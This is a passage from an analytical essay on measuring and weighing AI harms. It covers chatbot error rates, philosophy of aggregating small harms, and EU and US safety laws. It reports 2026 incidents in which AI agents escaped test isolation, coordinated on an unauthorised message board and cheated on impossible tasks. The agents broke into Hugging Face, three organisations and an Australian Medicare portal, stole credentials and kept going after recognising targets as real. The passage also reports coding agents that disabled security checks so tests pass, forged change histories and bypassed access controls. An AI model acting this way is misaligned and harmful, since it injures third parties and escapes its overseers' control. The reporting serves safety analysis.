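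OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut ChatGPT's bad replies by 65%. Weekly users grew about 1.7 times from July 2025 to September 2026, so each user would also have had to send about 1.7 times as many messages of this kind to cancel the improvement. That is possible, since people were confiding in chatbots more. On emotional reliance, the newer and more capable model failed more often, and use was growing too.

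Failures other than emotional reliance can also be more common in more capable models. GPT-4o, for example, gave delusional replies more often than the less capable GPT-4 Turbo. Greater capability tends to reduce factual mistakes, such as wrong dates, because companies train models towards tests that reward correct answers, but it doesn't reliably reduce faults that users enjoy.

People may also check a better model less. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong and users catch half of the mistakes. Then 7.5% of answers are wrong and believed. If the error rate falls to 9% but users catch only one mistake in six, that share is still 7.5%, and any growth in use would increase the number of wrong answers people act on.

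## What harm can a capable system do with little reach?

The most capable systems tend to have little reach because companies often restrict their strongest models. But in 2026 some of them did damage while their makers were still testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests and training.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

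In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and began to exchange messages. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

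The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

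Hugging Face detected the intrusion about two days after the agents first ran code on its servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had in late May seen one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

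Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI deactivated the model that had led the attack, paused some training and extended its automated monitoring to more tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

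The damage was small compared with the access the agents had. They held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, code and cloud accounts, but they were trying to pass a test, and most of what they took related to it. An attacker could have used the same access to try to spread malicious software by altering files that other people download.

### Anthropic's six test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

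In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three incidents.

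Anthropic found the earliest incidents on 24 July, three to four months after they happened in April. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The malicious package did much less damage than it might have because the public registry's security system removed it after about an hour. If it had stayed up for 30 days and kept reaching 15 computers an hour, it would have run on about 10,800. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests, told the organisations it could reach, and asked METR to review what had happened. It also promised to monitor test records more closely.

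### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and officials rated the impact as low.

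Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline from documents released to parliament.

- OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- On 10 September, it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- Government staff first read the email about 36 hours later.
- On 15 September, 88 days after the breach, they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.

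OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Ministers had first described the agents' contact with three other government sites as normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, including some that was not public.

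The government set up a review, and the responsible minister asked for the statistics to be moved to a better-protected site. OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors training in real time, which allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the earlier warning.

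### Counting actions and systems

These cases show that the number of actions an agent takes and the number of systems it touches are better measures of its reach than its number of users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, but they took about 17,600 recorded actions in under five days, or more than 160 an hour. One run of Anthropic's research model scanned 9,000 targets.

Counting the people affected also understates the harm of the Medicare breach, because it leaves out the cost of finding out what the agents did. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, so a 90-day review would cost at least $45 million. Yet no patient is known to have lost any data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists ordinary data breaches in Australia for comparison, including one in which criminals exposed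 the information of about 12.9 million people held by the prescription service MediSecure.

An agent can also gain reach from whatever it breaks into. Mythos 5 had no users in its test, but once it published a package on a public registry, anyone who installed that package ran its code. An agent that took over a popular service could affect all the service's users, even if few people used the agent itself.

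### Severity and permissions

How much damage an agent can do depends partly on what its users let it do. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 problem reports about AI coding models and tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They filtered the reports with language models, checked the remaining 789 by hand, and confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary use. They rated 326 of these, about 60%, as high or critical in severity.

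The table gives their example for each of the five grades on their severity scale. The last column adds the access that such a failure requires.

| Grade | Example | Access the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Deletes 3,000 lines of working code, or wastes $2,400 on cloud services | Deleting files, or buying services |
| High | Forges a project's change history to hide errors | Rewriting project records |
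| Medium | Disables security code so that tests pass | Editing code |
| Low | Restructures code for no good reason | Editing code |
| Negligible | Writes code in poor style | None beyond suggesting code |

When a tool only suggests code, a programmer can reject a disastrous suggestion, but an agent that acts on its own removes that check. In the $2,400 case, a developer asked an agent to set up a small database. The agent chose an expensive one without warning, and the developer found out six months later from the bill, which should have been about $30. A $50 spending limit would have prevented almost all of the loss, even if the agent had made the same mistake.

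The 60% figure probably overstates how bad a typical failure is, since people are more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy line of code. Readers also can't calculate a failure rate from the study, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The study's examples suggest that failures are more severe when agents have more permissions, but proving this would take an experiment that gave the same agent different permissions for the same tasks.

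Permissions limit the damage only if the agent can't get around them. A weak agent mostly does damage within its permissions, but a capable one may find a way to get more. In 100 of the 547 cases, the agent bypassed access controls, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had never had permission to use the internet. Other controls can help: OpenAI repeated its cybersecurity test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

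### The ceiling and the count

These cases support a simple division of labour between capability and reach. Capability sets a ceiling on how much damage one failure can do, and reach, together with the failure rate, sets how many failures there are:

**aggregate harm ≤ number of failures × ceiling on one failure**

An agent that can break into a hospital's computers could do far more harm in a single run than another system could do with any one of its billions of wrong answers about museums. A company therefore can't judge a capable agent's risk from its number of users.

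The division is useful but too simple, since even the teacher-scoring system, which had almost no capability, led to people losing their jobs. The damage one failure can do also depends on the victims' defences. Claude got into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". A less capable model might have managed these breaches too.

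Adding agents can also make the worst possible harm more severe. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Together, the 700 agents caused one serious failure instead of the 700 minor ones they might have caused separately.

### The main cases side by side

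The table compares the main cases so far. The capability ratings are rough judgements relative to the best AI systems of the time.

| Case | Reach | Failure rate | Severity | Duration | Capability | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher scores | Thousands of teachers | Unknown | Some lost jobs | Years | Very low | Firings the scores caused |
| Facebook's ranking in Myanmar | Most internet users there | Unknown | Possible contribution to mass killings and expulsions | Years | Low | The ranking's share of the blame |
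| Scam ads on Meta's services | 15 billion views a day | Four or five per user per day | Lost money | At least a year | Low | Losses beyond other frauds |
| Social media and wellbeing | Billions of people | Doesn't apply | Small on average, perhaps severe for some | Years | Low | Effect on children |
| Google's AI Overviews | Over 2 billion users a month | 9% of test answers | Mostly trivial, sometimes dangerous | Continuing | Middling | Error rate on real searches |
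| GPT-4o's flattering update | Some of 500 million weekly users | Never published | Mostly mild, sometimes dangerous | Four days | Fairly high | People hurt |
| Claude's misleading conversations | Claude's consumer users | 0.076% of conversations | False beliefs, some acted on | One-week sample | High | People hurt |
| Coding agents | Unknown | Unknown | 60% of confirmed cases high or critical | Up to six months | Middling to high | Number of tasks done safely |
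| Hugging Face intrusion | 700 agents, 41 servers | About 1–4% of agents | Stolen credentials and code | Five days | Very high | What else the access allowed |
| Anthropic's test runs | Six runs, three organisations | 0.004% of runs | Stolen credentials and data | Unnoticed for up to four months | High | Further effects on the victims |
| Medicare portal | One agent, one portal | Unknown | Non-public statistics | 88 days until the portal closed | High | Similar breaches not yet found |

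Myanmar and the teacher scores are among the worst cases for the people affected, while the agent incidents have so far done little confirmed damage to anyone outside the organisations involved. But the cases in the table can't be ranked by total harm, because the units differ and most rows lack a failure rate, a baseline or both.

The weaker systems in the table also seem to have wider reach. This may be because people rarely write about weak systems with few users, and companies have held back their strongest models. The table therefore has no row for a very capable agent with broad permissions and a billion users, although that combination could do the most harm.

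A system's past record also doesn't show the worst harm it can do. Suppose a chatbot makes a million mistakes a year that cost $10 each, for a total of $10 million. An agent fails only 100 times a year, but each failure has a 99% chance of costing $10,000 and a 1% chance of costing $1 billion. In 37% of years, none of the $1 billion failures happens, and the agent's failures cost $1 million, a tenth of the chatbot's total. Averaged over many years, they cost about $1 billion a year, 100 times the chatbot's total.

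OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and the most severe it has found is the Hugging Face intrusion, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). If there have been 100 incidents without a catastrophe, then by the rule of three the chance of the next one being a catastrophe could still be as high as 3%. That limit assumes that later incidents will resemble earlier ones, and OpenAI warns that they may not. In all of these cases, nobody had told the agents to harm the organisations they broke into, but Kwon told the Australian hearing that other people might use agents to do so deliberately.

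## How should many small harms be weighed against one catastrophe?

A chatbot's million $10 mistakes and an agent's rare billion-dollar mistake are easy to compare, because both are sums of money. Comparing a million wasted minutes with a death is harder. Someone who dies forty years early loses about 21 million minutes, so even if a wasted minute were as bad as a minute of lost life, a million of them would equal less than a twentieth of a death. A hundred million would equal nearly five deaths, but philosophers disagree about whether adding up minutes this way is meaningful.

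### Do harms that nobody notices count?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times a day. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but is in severe pain by the end of the day. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims end the day in the same pain, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers, and he thought it absurd to conclude that they do nothing wrong.

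Parfit concluded that pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing. If an unnoticeable change never made pain worse, the pain after each of a thousand turns would be no worse than the pain just before it, so severe pain would be no worse than mild pain.

*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) examines Parfit's two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Each torturer may impose a large total of suffering by pressing a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand people, or may do wrong by joining a group that together causes severe pain. To decide between these explanations, Parfit imagined a Single Torturer who presses the button once, acting alone, when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit thought this torturer still acts wrongly, which supports counting the tiny effects themselves. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic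 risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are, handles tiny effects on many people better than Parfit's framework does. An act that nobody notices can still raise a person's chance of an injury they would notice.

In Parfit's example, all million turns of the switch fall on the same thousand people. If each turn fell on a different person, nobody would feel anything. Harm from chatbots can also be spread out or concentrated. One flattering reply to each of a million users is like the spread-out version, while a month of flattery to one lonely user who writes hundreds of messages a day is more like the torture. Two writers in The New York Times (2018) compared Parfit's Harmless Torturers to people who join in shaming someone on social media. One mocking comment may cause little or no pain, but several hundred can devastate the target.

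### Can small harms to different people outweigh a death?

Few would deny that small harms matter when they pile up on one person, but people disagree much more about small harms spread across different people.

Suppose a company has time to fix only one of two faults in its chatbot. The first will kill a person with forty years left to live. The second will waste one minute for each of 100 million people. Now suppose the second fault will instead leave 1,000 people unable to walk.

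Someone who simply adds up the harm would leave the deadly fault unfixed in both cases. The wasted minutes add up to 190 years. If losing the use of their legs takes away a fifth of the value of forty years for each of the 1,000 people, together they lose the equivalent of 8,000 years.

The philosopher Norcross (1997) defended this kind of addition in *Comparing Harms* with a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are together worse than one mild ankle sprain, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries up to death. In his short version, a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, so ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death.

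Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either reject a link in the chain or deny that the links together lead to the conclusion. Rejecting the link at death means saying that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe. Accepting every link but denying the conclusion means that one outcome could be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Norcross thinks it overwhelmingly plausible that "better than" doesn't work that way. If it did, the driver of a runaway trolley that must cause the death, the broken legs or the headaches would have no permissible choice, because each outcome would be worse than one of the others.

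He also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, but few people think the country is obliged to impose one, although most drivers gain only convenience from going faster.

Yudkowsky used a much larger number in "Torture vs. Dust Specks" (2007). He asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse. In a follow-up, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, he discusses Paul Gowder's objection that the case for adding up harms also depends on intuition.

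Real products never reach such numbers. If all eight billion people alive lost one minute each, the total would be about 15,000 years, the same as 380 people each dying forty years early. So even someone who adds up all harms would think a disaster that killed a thousand such people was worse. Yudkowsky also stipulated that the specks had no later consequences, such as car crashes. Real small harms often have them, as in Rose's argument that a slight shift in a whole population pushes some people into illness. If a wasted minute delayed an ambulance for one person in ten million, and that person died, the 100 million wasted minutes would cause ten deaths. The company should then fix that fault even if the wasted minutes themselves don't matter.

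Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), rejected adding up different people's losses. In his example, also discussed in Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006), a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Taurek denied that we must save the five, and would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He reasoned that each person loses only their own life, and nobody's loss gets bigger because others die too. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants that this may be true, but argues that the extra people's losses should still count for something.

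Taurek also argued that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that a bystander therefore isn't obliged to save the life either. Parfit (1978) questioned this inference in *Innumerate Ethics*. The man may be allowed to favour himself, but the bystander's own arm isn't at stake.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it because of what it would do to them, and he doesn't let people combine their complaints. In his best-known example, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching. A billion viewers would lose 250 million hours of football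 between them, so adding up the losses would probably favour leaving him there until the match ends. Bertram doubted that most people would share Scanlon's conviction.

Scanlon does let numbers break ties. In a passage Brooks quotes, he argues that when we can save either one person or two from the same harm, the second person on the larger side has to make a difference. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that he "was under no illusion" that he had solved the problem.

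Many people want to prevent the paralyses but ignore the wasted minutes. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a principle that supports both judgments by adding up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a test for which claims are strong enough. A person's claim counts if she would be permitted to avoid her own harm rather than prevent a stranger's greater one. For example, she may save her legs rather than a stranger's life, but she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

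| View | One life or 100 million wasted minutes? | One life or 1,000 people's legs? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up every harm | Save the minutes | Save the legs |
| Never count numbers | Save the life | Either choice is allowed |
| Consider only individual complaints | Save the life | Save the life |
| Add up only comparable claims | Save the life | Save the legs |
| Always help whoever would lose most | Save the life | Save the life |

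If we compare only individual complaints, we should save the life in both cases, because death is the strongest single complaint and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument covers only equal harms. Voorhoeve nevertheless credits Scanlon with a view like his own, on which we should save the legs. Of 532 people surveyed online, 63.9% said that enough paralyses could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could, a combination that only the view about comparable claims supports. Another 31.2% said that neither could, and 4.1% said that both could. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

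Counting only comparable claims can make a choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose a company can fix only one of two faults. One will cause 1,000 people to lose a hand, and the other will give a billion people a day-long migraine. If a migraine is comparable to losing a hand, the billion migraines may be worse. The company then discovers a third fault, which will kill one person, and it can still fix only one. Migraines aren't comparable to a death, so they no longer count, but lost hands still do, and 1,000 of them outweigh one death. The company should now save the hands, even though it won't fix the deadly fault. Voorhoeve defends his principle against this objection, but I doubt many safety teams could easily explain such reversals.

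### Risks instead of certain deaths

The company in these examples knows exactly what each fault will do, and Voorhoeve discusses only choices of that kind. Real companies know only the risks when they release software.

Norcross (1998) argued in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that enough small harms can outweigh a death. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, about five of them will die, which is worse than one death. But most people would run that risk to avoid a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a shop for painkillers. Five million such headaches therefore seem worse than five million such risks, and so worse than one death. The weak point is that someone who accepts a small risk for her own relief hasn't agreed that a stranger should die for it.

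A release might spare each of five million users a headache but expose each to a one-in-a-million chance of death. For any one user, avoiding the headache may matter more than that risk, yet there is a 99% chance that at least one user dies. Discounting each user's risk favours the release, while counting the deaths that will almost certainly follow may not. *On Limited Aggregation* cites work by the philosopher Michael Otsuka on how to discount harms by their probability.

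Wide use also multiplies small chances of a catastrophe. Parfit warned that engineers who ignored one-in-a-million risks would soon cause a nuclear disaster. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, they would run that risk a million times in ten days, with a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. If each conversation with a chatbot carried a one-in-a-million risk, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would run that risk a million times in about 15 minutes.

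### What the total leaves out

Some reasons for treating harms differently don't depend on whether they add up.

Some harms, such as a wrong date, are easy to reverse, while others, such as a death, are permanent. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because serious physical harm, unlike a loss of convenience, prevents people from pursuing most of what they want to do in life. Diffuse harms aren't always reversible either. For example, the political effects of X's algorithm seemed to remain after researchers switched it off.

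It also matters whether anyone can identify the victims, because they can't be compensated otherwise. Norcross argues that anonymity doesn't make a death less bad. In his example, a governor who kills the few survivors of a disaster in New York acts just as wrongly if he does it by bombing the city, so that nobody can ever learn who they were. But anonymity does prevent compensation. Anthropic could contact two of the three organisations its agents broke into, whereas nobody can say which teenagers became depressed because of social media.

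Even a known victim may not know whom to blame. Neumann and Singh describe an employee who tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and a third component writes the reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

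Extinction also differs from every other harm because it leaves no one to learn from it. People can learn from ordinary disasters as well as from many small harms. Engineers learn a great deal from a plane crash that kills hundreds, often more quickly than they would from years of small, scattered failures.

The people who bear the harm may not be the ones who benefit. Defenders of high speed limits can say that drivers chose the risk and voted for the government that allowed it. Norcross replies that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and that the victims include children and pedestrians. AI products have similar victims. The teachers O'Neil describes, who lost their jobs over their scores, had not chosen the scoring system, and the Munich publishers whom Google's AI Overviews associated with scams could be harmed without using Google.

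### When diffuse harm becomes a catastrophe

So far, the small harms and the catastrophe have been alternatives. Some researchers think that enough small harms could cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption slowly weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

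Many small harms could make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a society collapses in a crisis only if five independent safeguards all fail, and that each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of collapse is one in 100,000. If diffuse harm doubles each safeguard's chance of failing to 20%, collapse becomes 32 times as likely, with a chance of 32 in 100,000.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that doesn't require AI to fail. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose much of their influence, and companies or governments that keep relying on people may lose out to those that switch to AI. People may eventually be unable to reverse the change. The harm formula would miss this catastrophe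 because the failure rate could be zero.

The situation resembles the Harmless Torturers, with society as the victim. One company that replaces its staff makes no noticeable difference to how much influence people have, but thousands of companies doing so might. Because these small changes all affect the same institutions, the dispute about adding up harms to strangers hardly matters here. Scanlon and Taurek could both object to the outcome because each person would lose something enormous.

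Kasirzadeh's hypothesis faces several objections. Societies notice diffuse harms and respond, as Australia did with its under-16 rule and American states did with their case against Meta, though both took years. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because almost any social problem could count as a sign of weakening and there is no agreed measure of how close a society is to collapse. The best experiments on feeds have found small effects on political attitudes, which is some evidence against rapid damage, but the experiments lasted only weeks or months.

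Gradual disempowerment also depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at most work, so the danger comes from what AI can do as well as how widely it is used. Owners and voters might still direct AI systems, though Kulveit and colleagues think competition would weaken that control. The main disagreement is probably over how strong the competition would be and whether governments could agree to limit it.

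### Learning from early failures

People who support releasing AI systems early can accept most of these arguments. They think that early failures are mostly small and reversible, and that learning from them makes a much worse failure less likely. Suppose the lessons cut the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 1% to 0.5%, which saves 5,000 lives on average. If each victim would have lived another forty years, that would justify wasting 13 minutes for every person on Earth, even if every wasted minute counts in full. Scanlon and Voorhoeve give wasted minutes even less weight against deaths, so refusing to add up small harms strengthens the case for early release, as long as the early harms are small.

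If early release leads to suicides or untreated illness, the choice is between some people's lives and others', and the people who die early haven't agreed to risk their lives so that others can learn from the failures. Opponents of early release also doubt that its lessons would help prevent a catastrophe. Learning to make a chatbot less flattering may do little to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers. If Kasirzadeh is right, diffuse failures may even make a disaster more likely by weakening the institutions that would have to respond to it.

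The benefits also depend on somebody noticing the failures. If a company learns enough each year to halve the annual harm, the total will never exceed twice the first year's harm, however long the product lasts. If it learns nothing, twenty years of use will cause twenty times the first year's harm. People notice a disaster at once but may not notice a diffuse harm for years.

How widely a company needs to release a system is a separate question. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 10,000. Its makers notice the fault after 400 failures, then take three days to fix it.

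| Share of conversations with the new model | Time until makers notice | Failures while they fix it | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About an hour | 30,000 | 30,400 |
| 10% | About 10 hours | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| 1% | Four days | 300 | 700 |

With 700 failures instead of 30,400, the company learns the same lesson and waits only four days longer. That is a good reason to release a system to a few people first rather than to everyone at once. But a small release can't reveal harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A society could learn about those harms only by taking the risk, and by then it might be unable to reverse them.

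## Which harms do laws and company safety rules count?

People who write safety rules have to decide how to weigh small harms against a catastrophe, because they must set which systems a rule covers and how much damage counts. Most decide whether to cover a system by how widely it is used or by what it can do, and some also require a minimum number of victims in a single event.

### Tests of reach

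The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year their owners must assess how the service could harm minors, elections or users' physical and mental wellbeing, among other things, and reduce those risks. Under the Act's preamble, they should consider how severe and likely each harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to reverse.

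That is close to the harm formula, and it doesn't depend on capability, so the DSA can cover a simple recommender system as well as an advanced chatbot. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot in this top tier, as a "very large online search engine" (the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 6% of their yearly worldwide revenue (Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

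It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT through ordinary chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They think chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. A narrow reading of the designation would leave out the long personal conversations in which most of the known crises seem to have developed.

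The designation also gives approved outside researchers a right to request data for studying these risks. For instance, they could ask how often ChatGPT replies badly to people in distress.

The main weakness is that companies assess themselves. X's three yearly reports don't mention its chatbot Grok as a risk (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*), although people used Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to make at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Outside auditors check the reports, but many declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes it harder to see whether anything improved.

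The reports do cover some diffuse harms. Google's 2026 report added risks from people's use of AI around suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Meta's report described fraudsters who bought more than 570 ads that drew almost a million views, a figure that came from a Spanish-language fact-checker. That is far below the 15 billion scam ads a day in Meta's internal estimate.

A test based on user numbers also misses small services with high failure rates. An app with 4.5 million EU users and a failure rate of 1% fails as many people as one with 45 million users and a rate of 0.1%, but it has none of the extra duties. Companion apps may be an example, since they attract people who want emotional attachment. The test would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face either, because they had no public users.

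### Tests of capability

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), such a risk has three parts:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society.
- It can spread at scale.

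The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A middling model with two billion users can therefore fail to meet the first part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, however much harm it does. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. Google hasn't published the number of operations used to train the lightweight models behind AI Overviews, so outsiders can't tell whether they exceed this threshold. Facebook's ranking software falls outside these rules because it isn't a general-purpose model.

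Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria, including how widely a model is used, that the European Commission can use to classify individual models as posing systemic risk. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The number of registered end users also matters, but the annex sets no threshold for it. The Commission could classify a popular but less capable model this way if it were willing to argue that the model's impact equals that of the most advanced ones.

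Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that flatters people because they like being flattered. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives public mental health as an example, but they decide whether a particular problem qualifies.

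The Act's reporting duty is wider. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and a single death counts if a malfunction led to it, even indirectly. That could cover a death after bad medical advice, but only if the developer learns of the death and accepts that the advice led to it.

This duty has been hard to apply even to the most visible incidents. On 6 November 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A company is much less likely to notice a death that follows a private conversation than an escaped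 agent.

### More than fifty people in a single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and all developers of such models must report critical safety incidents. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

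- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The bill originally required 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. An earlier draft of SB 53 also had a threshold of 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators in both states halved the number of victims but still count only harm from a single incident. The amended New York law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first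 violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

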